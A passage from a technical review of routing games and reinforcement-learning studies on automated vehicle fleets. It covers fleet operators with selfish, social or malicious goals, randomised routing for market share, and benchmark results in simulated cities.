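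The method also chooses which trips to control, and between which places. In Sioux Falls, 13% is enough only if the operator controls the right ones. A fleet with the same share of every kind of trip could need far more.

A smaller fleet may still achieve much of the saving. In the running example, an operator with 40% of traffic achieves 64% of the saving. But finding the best routes for a fleet too small to reach the optimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so researchers use rules of thumb. One of them, Largest Latency First, fills the routes used in the system optimum to their optimal levels, from slowest to fastest, until no fleet cars remain.

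These calculations require the travel-time curves. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) shows how an operator could do without them on series-parallel networks with one origin and destination. The operator tries a set of fleet routes, observes the resulting equilibrium, and adjusts. The method needs at most as many trials as there are roads to find the smallest fleet that produces a given target pattern. But drivers' route choices have to settle before each observation. At the learning speed estimated for Ann Arbor, removing 95% of a deviation takes about 32 working days, so 20 trials would take about two and a half years.

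### When coordination hurts those who coordinate

Total travel time does not always fall when more cars come under common control. Catoni and Pallottino (1991) gave numerical examples of this in *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes* and warned that such cases matter for systems that reroute vehicles to reduce congestion. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) built on these examples in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* and found cases in which a group of drivers lengthens its own trips by coordinating.

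In one of their examples (here scaled to minutes), two groups with one unit of traffic each can use a shared road that takes 10 minutes per unit of traffic on it. The first group can also use a road that always takes 19 minutes, and the second a road that always takes 28. If all drivers choose their own routes, the whole second group takes the shared road, and drivers from the first group join until it also takes 19 minutes, so every trip takes 19 minutes.

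When one operator routes the second group, an extra car on the shared road adds 19 minutes of its own travel time and 10 minutes of delay to the operator's other cars. This total of 29 minutes exceeds the 28 minutes on the alternative road, so the operator moves some cars there. Drivers from the first group take their place, so the shared road still takes 19 minutes. At equilibrium, a tenth of the fleet is on the 28-minute road. The fleet's mean time is then 19.9 minutes, while the first group's is still 19 minutes.

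By then the operator can't recover the loss by rerouting its cars, because the whole first group is on the shared road and the trip would take 20 minutes if the operator sent its cars back. An operator that committed first would foresee this and leave all its cars on the shared road.

Another example has two operators, each with a private road, and a third road that both can use. Travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. It rises by 10 minutes per unit of traffic on the first operator's road and on the shared road, and by 20 minutes per unit on the second operator's road. The first operator has 2 units of traffic and the second has 3. When drivers choose their own routes, the first group stays on its private road and every trip takes 20 minutes, which is also the system optimum. When operators choose the routes, the first moves some cars to the shared road, where most of the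 delay they cause falls on the other fleet. At equilibrium, the mean time is 17.3 minutes for the first fleet and 23.4 for the second, and the overall mean is almost 5% higher than when drivers chose for themselves.

Both paradoxes require some roads to be open to only one of the two groups. This is common in cities, where people travel between different places.

### Several competing operators

Cominetti and colleagues show that if travel times are linear, total delay with any number of operators is at most 1.5 times the optimum, compared with 4/3 for individual drivers. For two operators the bound is 1.17. The bound rises quickly as the travel-time curves get steeper, and their method gives no bound for polynomials of degree four. They also construct a fourth-degree example in which total delay is 2.29 times the optimum, above the limit of 2.15 for individual drivers.

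The paradoxes disappear when the operators all have fleets of the same size that travel between the same two places. Equilibria are then at least as efficient as with individual drivers, whatever the network, and having fewer operators makes them more efficient. In the running example, if n equal operators divide all the traffic, each one counts 1/n of the external delay on every road. The result is the same as if every car chose individually with w = 1/n:

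x = (2n + 1)/(3n + 3)

With one operator, x is 1/2 and the mean trip takes 22.5 minutes. Two operators achieve 89% of the possible saving, three achieve 75%, and ten achieve 33%. As the number of operators grows, x approaches 2/3, its value at user equilibrium.

Haurie and Marcotte proved this limit for general networks in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983). Under suitable assumptions, total traffic approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of operators grows and each one's share of traffic shrinks. Wan extended the result to parallel roads on which a few fleets keep their size while the others shrink. Wan's result justifies the calculations above, in which one large fleet shares the roads with a continuum of drivers.

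*Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) shows, using Pigou's two roads, that the outcome can depend on how operators divide the market. In the version used earlier, one road always takes 60 minutes and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by its share of traffic. If each of two operators has at least a third of the cars, both put the same number on the second road, and the mean trip takes 46.7 minutes. If one has 20%, it sends all its cars to the second road, where the trip takes 36 minutes. The larger operator keeps more of its own cars off that road and averages 48 minutes. The overall mean is 45.6 minutes, close to the optimum of 45.

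Competition between operators can become less efficient if one commits to its routes first. In *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, Goldberg and Polpinit (2007) describe two operators with 60% and 40% of the traffic. Scaled to minutes, the travel time on one road is 50 minutes multiplied by its share of the traffic, and the other road always takes 60 minutes. If the operators choose simultaneously, the larger fleet averages 46.7 minutes and the smaller 40. If the larger operator commits first, it puts all its cars on the first road, and the smaller one responds by moving a quarter of its fleet to the slower road. The larger fleet then averages 45 minutes and the smaller 48.75, and the overall mean rises by 5.7%. Goldberg and Polpinit prove that, for two operators on parallel roads with linear travel times, commitment can raise total delay by at most 32%.

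The smaller fleet would have done better without an operator. Individual drivers would all have stayed on the first road, because it never takes more than 50 minutes. The larger operator would then have gained nothing by crowding it, and the individual drivers' trips would have taken 40 minutes.

### What the calculations assume about human drivers

Every result with a leader assumes that drivers respond to the fleet's routes by settling into a new user equilibrium. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), in *TASR*, object that real drivers can't see which routes the controlled cars have taken and can't coordinate with one another. They would have to learn from their own trips. The next section describes simulations of fleets that face drivers who adapt slowly in this way.

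The first day can be very different from the equilibrium. Suppose an operator replaces half of the drivers on each road in the running example and sends all its cars to B to enforce the system optimum. Until the remaining humans react, only a third of traffic is on A, which takes 16.7 minutes, while B takes 26.7 minutes. The mean trip still takes 23.33 minutes, as it did before the replacement, and gets shorter only as humans on B move to A.

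The calculations also assume that every controlled car follows its instructions. That is reasonable for robotaxis, but Sharon and colleagues had in mind drivers who accept a payment and then respond to tolls. In the model of Brown and colleagues, travellers are less likely to accept a recommended route if it takes longer than the one they would have chosen. An operator that relied on voluntary compliance would therefore lose followers if it sent cars to B to enforce the system optimum, because those cars would have longer trips.

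## Simulating a fleet against drivers who keep learning

The fleet calculations so far assume that human drivers settle into a new equilibrium after every change. A simulation can instead let each driver learn from their own trips while the operator responds to the drivers day by day. Jamróz and colleagues posted such a simulation as a preprint in September 2024, and the journal version of February 2025 adds an experiment in which drivers can join or leave the fleet. Both versions follow the timetable of the replacement experiment described earlier. An operator takes over some of the 1,000 cars on day 200, and the researchers compare travel times on days 101 to 200 with those on days 301 to 400. The two routes, A and B, take 5(1 + (q/500)²) and 15(1 + (q/800)²) minutes respectively, where q is the number of cars on the route.

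1. On day 1, every driver expects the travel times of empty roads, 5 minutes on A and 15 on B, and picks a route at random.
2. The program counts the cars on each route and calculates the day's travel times.
3. Each driver updates only their estimate for the route they took, giving today's time a weight of 0.2.
4. Drivers choose again the next day, and the cycle repeats.
5. After day 200, the operator learns each day how many humans have chosen each route, then splits its own cars in the way that best serves its goal on that day alone.

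Each driver also has a fixed liking or dislike for each route, worth some number of minutes, which the program draws once from a Gumbel distribution with spread s = 5. On nine days out of ten, the driver takes the route that seems better once this preference is added to the estimated time. On the tenth day they pick at random. When the estimates have caught up with the actual travel times, the human choices follow a slightly diluted logit formula:

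share of humans on A = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp((t_A − t_B)/5))

Drivers' estimates can be slow to catch up. A driver takes their less preferred route on only one day in 20, so after 100 days their original estimate for it still has a weight of about 37% on average in their current one. Jamróz and colleagues report that the system had settled by day 301 in most cases, but anyone copying this design should check that a longer adjustment period gives the same result.

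### What to measure

Three ratios of mean travel times compare the periods before and after the replacement. A value above 1 means an improvement in the first two ratios and a faster fleet in the third.

- **Effect of switching to the fleet:** the humans' time before, divided by the fleet's time after.
- **Effect of remaining a human driver:** the humans' time before, divided by the humans' time after.
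- **Fleet advantage:** the humans' time after, divided by the fleet's time after.

The first ratio is the product of the other two. The fleet advantage can therefore exceed 1 even when everyone is travelling more slowly, if human drivers have slowed down more than the fleet. The optimality gap and the equity gap, introduced earlier, measure the distance from the system optimum and the spread of travel times across drivers, respectively.

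Jamróz and colleagues also calculate the human drivers' travel times with their route preferences included. These adjusted times mostly changed in the same way as the actual times, so the main results don't depend on whether a driver on the slower road is mistaken or prefers it.

### Five goals for the operator

The operator minimises a weighted sum of the fleet's and the humans' total travel times. Jamróz and colleagues study five pairs of weights.

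| Goal | Weight on fleet's time | Weight on humans' time | Result at small shares | Result at large shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, humans lose | Humans gain, and are faster than the fleet |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Humans gain, fleet loses | Fleet loses heavily |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Humans gain, fleet loses | System optimum; both gain at very large shares |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | As for selfish | Travel times oscillate, both lose |
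| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | As for selfish | Travel times oscillate, both lose |

In the earlier sections, an "altruistic" car counted its own time and everyone else's equally, which is the social goal here. An altruistic operator in this simulation ignores its own cars' travel time, which Jamróz and colleagues suggest might suit vehicles carrying goods that don't perish. A malicious operator might hope to force other cars out of part of the network and control it later. The disruptive goal is meant to be milder but isn't by much, because the operator counts harm to human drivers nine times as heavily as its own delay.

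### Why a small selfish fleet gains here

In this simulation, a small fleet has a faster road to exploit. Solving the formulas for the all-human network puts 66% of drivers on A, which takes 13.8 minutes, while B takes 17.6. The difference persists because some drivers prefer B and others are trying it out. If humans were at an exact user equilibrium, both roads would take equally long, and a small fleet would have no faster road to exploit.

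Suppose the operator takes over 100 cars. About 66 of them were already on A, and the operator sends the other 34 there too. Route A slows down, and about 20 of the remaining 900 humans leave it for B, so A ends up with about 13 more cars than before. The fleet's trips are still 0.9 minutes shorter than the average human trip before the replacement, because none of its cars uses B, the slower road. The humans' average trip gets 0.24 minutes longer.

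The next table shows settled states for a selfish operator, found by solving the model's formulas without random variation, not by simulation.

| Automated share α | Humans on A | Fleet on A | Humans' time | Fleet's time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | – | 15.11 | – | 15.11 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 100% | 15.35 | 14.18 | 15.23 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 71% | 15.20 | 15.01 | 15.15 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% | 14.78 | 15.18 | 14.98 |
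| 1 | – | 60% | – | 14.82 | 14.82 |

At α = 0.1, the effect of switching is 1.07, the effect of remaining is 0.98 and the fleet advantage is 1.08. As the fleet grows, its cars on A delay one another more, so the operator moves some of them to B. This reduces delays on A, where most humans drive. Jamróz and colleagues put the tipping point, beyond which humans do better than the fleet, at a share of around 25%. The formulas give 31%, which is close enough given that the simulated figure is approximate.

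The journal article is inconsistent about whether people who switched to a large selfish fleet are better off than before. According to its results section, the effect of switching falls below 1, but according to its discussion, it stays above 1. In the table the change is tiny either way, a loss of 0.07 minutes at α = 0.5 and a gain of 0.29 at α = 1.

### Perception spread and congestion

A small selfish fleet can save more time when human preferences vary more widely. With s = 20, A would be 7.3 minutes faster than B in the all-human network, and a single automated car that always took A would save 21% of the average human trip time. It would save 8.5% at s = 5 and nothing with s near zero.

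Large selfish fleets showed the reverse pattern in the simulations, helping human drivers most when s was small. Precise drivers crowd onto A until every trip takes 16.4 minutes, which is 1.6 minutes above the system optimum, so a fleet that spreads its cars out can shorten trips considerably. At s = 5, the humans' varied tastes already spread them across the routes, and the gap from the optimum is only 0.29 minutes.

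Jamróz and colleagues varied the number of cars from 250 to 2,600. With 250 cars, road A is hardly congested and is about 9 minutes faster than B, yet roughly a sixth of human drivers still take B. An automated car saves about a fifth of the average trip time by always taking A, which has room for many such cars. With 2,600 cars, moving a few drivers changes travel times so much that the two roads stay within about a minute of each other on a 46-minute trip, so switching to an automated car makes almost no difference. For intermediate traffic, the fleet is faster than human drivers according to the article's text, increasingly so at high shares, but slower according to a figure caption. The table above agrees with the caption once the fleet is large.

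### Fleets that help other drivers

At a share of 10%, the altruistic and social operators both send every car they control to B. By the same formulas, the humans' average trip falls from 15.1 minutes to 14.6, while the automated cars take 18.1. The average over all cars falls to 14.9.

A social operator needs about 22% of the cars to bring this network to the system optimum. The equity gap then rises from 1.8 minutes to 3.3, because B takes 6.7 minutes longer than A at the optimum. With a larger share of the cars, the operator returns some to A to keep total traffic at the optimum. People in the fleet have shorter trips than before the replacement only when the fleet includes about 80% of all cars.

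An altruistic operator keeps sending cars to B far beyond the optimum. At α = 0.5, humans would average 10.4 minutes and automated cars 22.2, for an overall mean of 16.3 minutes, more than a minute longer than with no fleet.

### Why an operator that wants delay keeps traffic moving around

A malicious operator sends all its cars to the road where they delay human travel most. While the fleet is small, this is always road A. At α = 0.4, the formulas still give a settled state, in which humans average 16.1 minutes and the fleet 15.6, both longer than before. Above roughly 45%, so many humans have moved to B that the fleet can delay them more there. The operator switches its cars to B, the humans gradually move back to A, and the cycle repeats. These oscillations appeared in the simulations at large shares under both the malicious and the disruptive goal.

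An operator that commits to a plan first does best by sending its whole fleet to a road picked at random. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* proves this for two roads. Suppose two identical roads each take 10 + 40x² minutes to drive when carrying a share x of the traffic, and the fleet makes up half of all cars. The operator gains nothing from splitting its fleet in any fixed proportion, because human drivers respond by choosing roads so that each carries half the traffic, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

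If a coin toss each morning decides which road the whole fleet takes, the human drivers can't tell which road to avoid, so they split evenly. One road then carries three quarters of the traffic and takes 32.5 minutes, while the other carries one quarter and takes 12.5. The human drivers average 22.5 minutes.

This works only because the travel-time curve bends upward. If travel time rose in a straight line with traffic, the average would still be 20. The proof that the two extremes are best also relies on the upward bend. Any intermediate split puts a road's traffic between its two extreme levels, where the curve lies below the straight line joining its end points. So for any plan that includes intermediate splits, some lottery between the two extremes gives humans longer trips. Human choices can settle under such a lottery even though travel times keep changing.

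An operator that responds to yesterday's or today's human traffic may do even better than one that tosses a coin. If 55% of humans are on one road in this example and the fleet joins them, the humans average 24.1 minutes. Over several days they drift to the other road, and once most of them are on it, the fleet follows. The operator benefits because humans learn slowly, and *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles* suggests that this less erratic pattern might also be harder for a city to detect. But drivers who worked out when the fleet was due to move could avoid it, which they couldn't do if the operator tossed a coin.

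### When operators compete for customers

The journal version of the simulation found a possible motive for running a malicious fleet, which nobody has an obvious reason to pay for. In one experiment, drivers could switch between driving and riding every day after the first replacement. They considered switching only if they expected to gain more than a minute, and the probability that they switched rose with the gain, reaching one half at 10 minutes. To account for the comfort of not having to drive, drivers multiplied the perceived time of a fleet trip by a discount factor between 0.3 and 1.

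The final fleet share hardly depended on the initial one. The malicious and disruptive goals produced the largest final shares over a range of discount factors, and the altruistic goal produced the smallest. A selfish fleet with no comfort advantage typically ended with about a fifth of the cars, and at that share the fleet gained and humans lost.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* makes market share the operator's explicit aim. Every car can drive itself, and drivers join the fleet by flicking a switch. To decide whether to join, each driver multiplies the average travel time the fleet offers them by a personal factor γ and compares the result with the expected time of the fastest route. γ is below 1 for people who like being driven and above 1 for people who dislike it.

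The operator can attract every driver with γ below 1 by copying the routes that human drivers would have chosen. It may also be able to run the network at the system optimum. One of the paper's examples is this report's running example with all times divided by ten. If all members take turns at the optimum and average 22.5 minutes, anyone with γ above 20/22.5 ≈ 0.89 would rather leave and drive on A, which takes 20 minutes. But the operator can assign routes according to γ. If half the drivers have γ = 1 and the other half have γ = 0.8, it can always send the first half to A and the second half to B. The second half experience their 25 minutes as 20, so nobody leaves.

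No fixed pattern can win over people with γ above 1, because they could always drive the fastest road themselves, so the operator has to make that road unpredictable. In the paper's main example (scaled to minutes), there are two identical roads, and each takes 10 minutes plus another 10 multiplied by its share of traffic. Nine tenths of drivers have γ = 0.7 and one tenth have γ = 1.3. Every day, the operator picks a road at random for the first group and sends the reluctant tenth down the other.

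| | Actual time | γ × time | Expected time when driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with γ = 0.7, always on the crowded road | 19 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Drivers with γ = 1.3, always on the quiet road | 11 | 14.3 | 15 |

Everybody stays in the fleet, although the mean trip takes 18.2 minutes instead of the 15 that an even split would give. The paper sketches how an operator could bring this about. The operator first copies human routing and attracts the enthusiastic 90% of drivers. It then sends them all to one road chosen at random, so drivers outside the fleet can't tell which road will be busy. Finally, it offers those remaining drivers the quiet road. The paper gives no timescale because nobody has good data on how readily people would switch.

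Travel times on each road would then cluster around two values, one near free flow and one in heavy congestion. If people who still drive mind being a minute late twice as much as being a minute early, they would do better to allow for the long trip when it occurs on more than a third of days. In the example it occurs on half of days, so an independent driver would leave 19 minutes before work starts and arrive 8 minutes early every other day.

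This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that independent drivers don't know which road is crowded before they choose, though a live traffic map might well show them. The second is that no self-driving cars choose their own routes. An enthusiast with such a car would expect a 15-minute trip that feels like 10.5 minutes, which is much better than the 13.3 the fleet provides.

### When randomised routing pays

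Competition between operators might also protect drivers. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulates 200 drivers for 300 days on two identical roads, with one or two fleets. If traffic splits evenly between the roads, every trip takes 10 minutes. Drivers' factors average 0.7 but vary widely, both between drivers and between the two operators, so about 12% of drivers have a factor above 1 for any given fleet. The operators know these factors. They charge no fares, and the city pays each operator in proportion to its number of users.

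Each operator promises every driver an average travel time. Drivers discount the promise if earlier ones proved too optimistic, and the latest trip counts for 20% of that judgement. The plain routing rule splits the fleet evenly, which is the system optimum here. A randomised rule picks a quiet road at random each day and reserves it for the most reluctant members. A refined version calculates how often each member needs the quiet road in order to stay.

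With a single fleet, the randomised rule won a larger market share than the plain one, and the refined version did better still. With two fleets, randomising did slightly better against a plain rival, which then had to change its own rule to stay competitive, but it had no consistent advantage against another randomiser. In every case, randomising made travel times longer on average and much more variable. The randomising operators also promised half the optimal travel time, while the plain ones promised 80% of it, so some of the extra customers may have come for the shorter promised time.

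Randomising therefore benefits the operator when attitudes to fleets are diverse, the operator knows them, and revenue depends only on market share. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the city pay the operator for a weighted mix of market share and the ratio of the optimal mean travel time to the actual one. When the two parts had about equal weight, the plain rule became competitive again. A first test in SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles, used 150 cars and two roads with stop signs. The randomised rule still won the larger market share, but the test didn't include the new payment scheme.

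### How far the results carry

All of these models have one origin and one destination, and nearly all the numerical results are for two parallel roads. Jamróz and colleagues argue that the effects would be stronger in real networks, because an operator would have more routes to exploit and real drivers are less consistent than simulated ones. This may be true of a small selfish fleet's gains, which come from human imprecision. The argument is less convincing for deliberate oscillation, because a fleet in a network with many origins and destinations would have to crowd many roads at once to leave drivers without a safe alternative.

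Perfect foresight matters less for a selfish or social operator than for a malicious one or one that maximises market share. Once traffic has settled, yesterday's counts are a good forecast of today's, so a selfish or social operator could come close to the simulated outcome without perfect foresight. A malicious operator has to know when the human majority has changed roads, and a market-share maximiser has to know what thousands of individuals think of riding in its cars. Both would have to estimate these things, and errors would make them less effective.

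Except in the proposed payment scheme, no authority in these models reacts to the operator's actions. A city would presumably step in if traffic on its bridges swung from free flow to gridlock, and *Market share maximizing strategies* urges policymakers to consider regulation. The predicted swings are best read as what an unregulated operator would have reason to try.

In larger networks, an operator can't compare every way to split its cars among routes each morning, and may not know the travel-time curves. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) therefore replace a third of the drivers in a simulated city network with automated cars that learn their routes by trial and reward.

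## Training automated cars by reinforcement learning in simulated cities

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. An operator who trains cars this way doesn't need to know the travel-time curves or predict how many humans will take each road, because the cars learn from their own trips. The method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning when several programs learn at once in an environment that each of them changes.

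### One day as one episode

To turn daily route choice into a learning problem, a researcher defines four things:

- The observation is what a car knows when it chooses, such as its departure time and the routes that earlier cars have taken.
- The action is one route from a short list prepared in advance.
- The reward is the travel time with a minus sign, so a shorter trip earns more.
- The episode, after which everything except the cars' learning starts afresh, is one day.

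A car's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions from its observations. Q-learning is a simple way to find one. The car keeps an estimate of each route's reward and corrects it after every trip, using the same rule with which Cominetti and colleagues modelled human drivers who see only their own trips. If the car expects −25 on route A but arrives after 20 minutes, for a reward of −20, a weight of 0.1 on today's reward moves the estimate to −24.5. The car usually takes the route with the best estimate, but on a small fraction of days it explores by picking a route at random. In deep Q-learning, a neural network calculates the estimates from the observation. This lets the car handle situations it has never met, but training the network usually takes many more trips than learning a short list of averages.

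Each car makes only one decision a day, so it never has to plan a sequence of decisions, but the other cars still make the problem hard.

### RouteRL and SUMO

Many of these experiments run in RouteRL, an open-source framework that handles the learning and passes the chosen routes to the traffic simulator SUMO. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) describes RouteRL and the studies built on it. A typical study is a replacement experiment with a training period added after the conversion. On each day of training, the cars choose routes in order of departure, SUMO simulates the traffic, and every automated car receives its reward and updates its policy. After training, the researchers test the finished policies.

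SUMO includes things that the BPR formula leaves out, such as queues and cars that give way at junctions. It also takes more computing time, since every day of learning requires another simulation of the traffic. Psarou prefers learning to the equilibrium solvers of game theory because learning can handle large numbers of cars and routes. The program does run at that scale, but so far the cars have mostly not learned good routes in large networks.

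### Why several learners disturb one another

If a single automated car is learning among 1,000 drivers and the others have settled on their routes, each road's travel time stays about the same from day to day. The car then only has to try both roads often enough to find out which is faster.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 cars in the running example are selfish learners and that the other 600 drivers stay on their usual roads, 400 on A and 200 on B. At first the learners choose at random, so 200 of them take each road. A then takes 22 minutes and B takes 24, and the learners correctly conclude that A is faster. If they all act on that, A carries 800 cars and takes 26 minutes, while B takes 22. If they all respond by moving to B, A takes 18 minutes and B takes 26. Each time, the learners' estimates are accurate when formed but become wrong because the learners' own moves change the traffic.

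Real algorithms change their policies more gradually, but the problem remains. Deep Q-learning makes it worse in one respect, because it usually trains its neural network on stored trips, many from when the other cars behaved differently. The stability test for groups that learn at different speeds also applies here, since a large group of fast learners can stop traffic from settling even when everyone else adjusts slowly.

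A shared reward also makes it hard for each car to learn the effect of its own choices, which machine-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose the operator rewards all 400 learners according to the mean travel time of all traffic. Starting from the user equilibrium, a car that moves from A to B improves that mean by 0.01 minutes. But if every learner explores on a tenth of days, and so spends 5% of days on its less favoured road, the other learners' exploration shifts the mean by about 0.04 minutes from day to day. The car would need roughly 150 days on each road to detect its own effect at two standard errors, and the other cars would have changed their policies in the meantime.

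### The main families of algorithm

The studies below mostly use standard algorithms developed for other multi-agent problems. They fall into four families:

- In independent Q-learning (IQL, or IDQN with deep networks), each car estimates the reward of every route and treats the other cars as part of the environment.
- Independent policy methods adjust the probabilities of the routes directly. IPPO limits how far each update can go, and ISAC adds a reward for randomness.
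- With a central critic, as in MAPPO and MASAC, a shared evaluator sees information from many cars during training, but each car later decides from its own observation.
- Value decomposition splits a team's reward into contributions from its members, either as a simple sum (VDN) or through a network that never lets a higher individual value lower the team's value (QMIX).

The choice of algorithm can change the equilibrium. If the weight on ISAC's randomness reward is fixed, the best policy for a car facing given travel times is exactly the logit formula, with that weight in place of s. A population of such cars would therefore tend towards a stochastic user equilibrium, even though no car misjudges travel times.

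### Twenty-two drivers and two routes

In *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025), Psarou, Akman and colleagues tested such algorithms on the network mentioned earlier, with 22 drivers and two equilibria. It is about the smallest network in which the algorithms could fail. A later version of the paper became a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

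Both equilibria arise because the short and long routes meet at a junction where cars from the short route must give way. If everybody takes the short route, nobody has to wait at the junction, but if everybody takes the long route, a driver who switched to the short one would have to wait for a gap in the traffic from the long route. The best pattern for the whole network is also the best for each car, so a conflict between private and public interests can't cause a bad outcome.

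A single automated car learned its best route easily. With ten automated cars, only two of the tested algorithms found the optimum within 8,000 days (32 years at 250 commutes a year), according to the 2025 version, and failures began with as few as four cars. In a more recent summary, Psarou also reports that some algorithms never find the optimum and others need the equivalent of years of commuting. The summary lists seven algorithms from all four families, so the difficulty is not limited to one family.

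Early exploration probably causes part of the trouble. While the cars still choose at random, a car that tries the short route has to wait for others that are only trying out the long one, so the short route looks worse than it would once all the cars had settled on it. Escaping a poor pattern can also require several cars to switch at once. If switching helped only when at least four of ten cars did it together, and each car took its less favoured route on 5% of days, enough cars would switch by chance on only about one day in 1,000. Even then, each car would have only that day's reward as evidence.

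The original experiment was unrealistically orderly, so in later tests the researchers varied departure times and let human drivers adapt to the automated cars. Under these conditions, the automated cars in the two-route network failed to reach the optimum even after extensive training. On a map of the German city of Ingolstadt, they also failed to converge after many days, and travel times kept fluctuating.

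### Converting a third of a city's drivers

An earlier experiment had a more favourable result. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of the drivers with automated cars trained by deep Q-learning. They used the reward to give these cars six goals, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones, much like the goals that Jamróz and colleagues gave their operator.

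The automated cars cut their travel times by up to 5%, and they were faster than the human drivers whenever their goal served their own interests. The effect on human drivers varied with the goal, and some goals were harder to learn than others. In this city network, at least, cars learning independently can find useful routes. The 5% gain is similar to that of a small selfish fleet in the two-route simulation, where the operator had perfect information and did not have to learn.

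### The Urban Routing Benchmark

A result from one network may depend on its layout, so researchers need a common set of tests. *URB* (Urban Routing Benchmark; Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides 29 real road networks from Ingolstadt and the region around Paris, with realistic demand patterns, ready-made algorithms and performance measures.

In the main test, human drivers had 200 days to settle. Automated cars then replaced 40% of them and trained for 6,000 days, and the researchers measured the result over another 100 days. They ran IQL, IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on the networks of Ingolstadt and the French towns of St. Arnoult and Provins. They compared each algorithm with three baselines, in which the cars keep choosing like humans, choose at random, or all take the route that would be fastest if their choice didn't affect traffic.

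Akman and colleagues report that many of the algorithms hardly beat random choice. Only QMIX did better than human drivers, and only in St. Arnoult, in most but not all runs. After the conversion, the remaining human drivers had longer trips, traffic as a whole moved more slowly, and cars drove longer distances. In every case, traffic was worse while the cars were still learning.

The simulated human drivers in this comparison also use a learning algorithm, a short formula that settled in 200 days. A neural network with 6,000 days of experience did worse than this formula. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence against using the neural-network algorithms for this task, but much weaker evidence that automated cars must route badly, because a company could install the formula in its cars.

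Akman and colleagues also varied demand and restricted the cars' information in St. Arnoult. They conclude that large populations, limited information and credit assignment are still unsolved problems for practical use. The favourable study with a third of drivers used a different network and different goals, so it doesn't contradict this, but it shows how much results depend on the test case.

### Whether human drivers keep learning

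The most important design choice in these experiments is whether human drivers keep learning after automated cars replace some of them. In many studies they do not, and each remaining human repeats the route choices they had settled on before. This makes training easier, but the study then measures how the automated cars adapt to fixed human behaviour, not a new equilibrium between the two groups.

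In the running example, suppose 40% of cars are automated and learn to minimise everyone's total travel time. If the human drivers don't change their routes, two thirds of them, or 40% of all traffic, stay on A. The automated cars can then create the system optimum if a quarter of them take A and the rest take B.

| | Automated cars on A | Humans on A | Share of all traffic on A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
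| Before the replacement | – | 67% | 0.667 | 23.33 |
| Policy trained against frozen humans, humans still frozen | 25% | 67% | 0.500 | 22.50 |
| The same policy once humans adapt | 25% | 94% | 0.667 | 23.33 |
| Policy trained against adapting humans | 0% | 100% | 0.600 | 22.80 |

A study that stopped at the second row would report the full possible saving of 0.83 minutes. But once the human drivers on B noticed that A was 5 minutes faster, they would switch to A until the saving was gone. A policy trained with human drivers who adapt sends every automated car to B and keeps 64% of the saving. Holding the human drivers' routes fixed during training therefore overstates the benefit and produces the wrong policy.

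Freezing human drivers' routes can also exaggerate harm. If the automated cars, which make up 40% of traffic, all crowded onto A by mistake, A would carry 80% of traffic and the mean trip would take 25.2 minutes with the humans' routes frozen. If the humans could react, enough of them would leave A to bring every trip back to 23.33 minutes. Some of the human drivers' losses in these simulations may therefore result from freezing their routes.

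The first version of the two-route test kept human choices fixed while the automated cars trained, and the main test of the Urban Routing Benchmark also treats human choices as settled. The benchmark can also run tasks in which humans adapt, according to the project's software page, COeXISTENCE's *Urban Routing Benchmark*. Human adaptation gives the automated cars another change to track, which makes it harder to tell why they fail to converge. Psarou and colleagues made the two-route test more realistic by adding adaptation and varying departure times together, but a failure under both changes doesn't show how much each contributed.

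Stopping the simulated human drivers from learning while the automated cars train is a reasonable simplification for comparing algorithms, because every algorithm faces the same task, but not for predicting what would happen in a city. Researchers who have already trained cars this way can check their results with fairly little extra work by letting the human drivers learn again after training, waiting until traffic settles, and seeing whether the results still hold.

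### Steering human drivers indirectly

A planner can also exploit human adaptation. In *Learning how to dynamically route autonomous vehicles on shared roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) train a single policy for a planner who controls all the automated cars. Human drivers in their model keep responding selfishly to traffic, so the planner can influence them only by changing how congested each road is. The last row of the table is a simple case, in which the automated cars make B busy enough that all humans choose A.

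The planner in this study makes repeated decisions while traffic is moving, rather than one choice a day. Accidents and surges in demand can congest a road so badly that it may recover only if enough cars avoid it. There are far too many possible traffic states for an exact calculation, so the researchers used deep reinforcement learning.

To judge the learned policy, the researchers worked out how to calculate the most efficient equilibrium on parallel roads and compared the results with it. This comparison is more informative than one with the previous travel time alone, because it shows how much improvement was possible. The policy made travel times much shorter under high demand and disturbances, which caused heavy congestion without it.

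A plausible explanation for the contrast with the two-route test is that a single policy controls every automated car, so no other learners disturb it, and the human drivers follow one known rule throughout training. The planner also acts for everybody, so it has no reason to let its cars compete for the same road. The study shows that learning can work under central control, but not that thousands of separately trained cars would reach the same result or that the policy would work on people who react differently from the simulated ones.

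### Other ways the results can mislead

Training may have been too short. If travel times were still changing when the researchers stopped, the result depends on the day they chose, and an algorithm that performs worse than another after 6,000 days might outperform it later. For a city, the more important objection is that training takes too long, since 6,000 working days are 24 years. A report should therefore show travel times throughout training, not just at the end.

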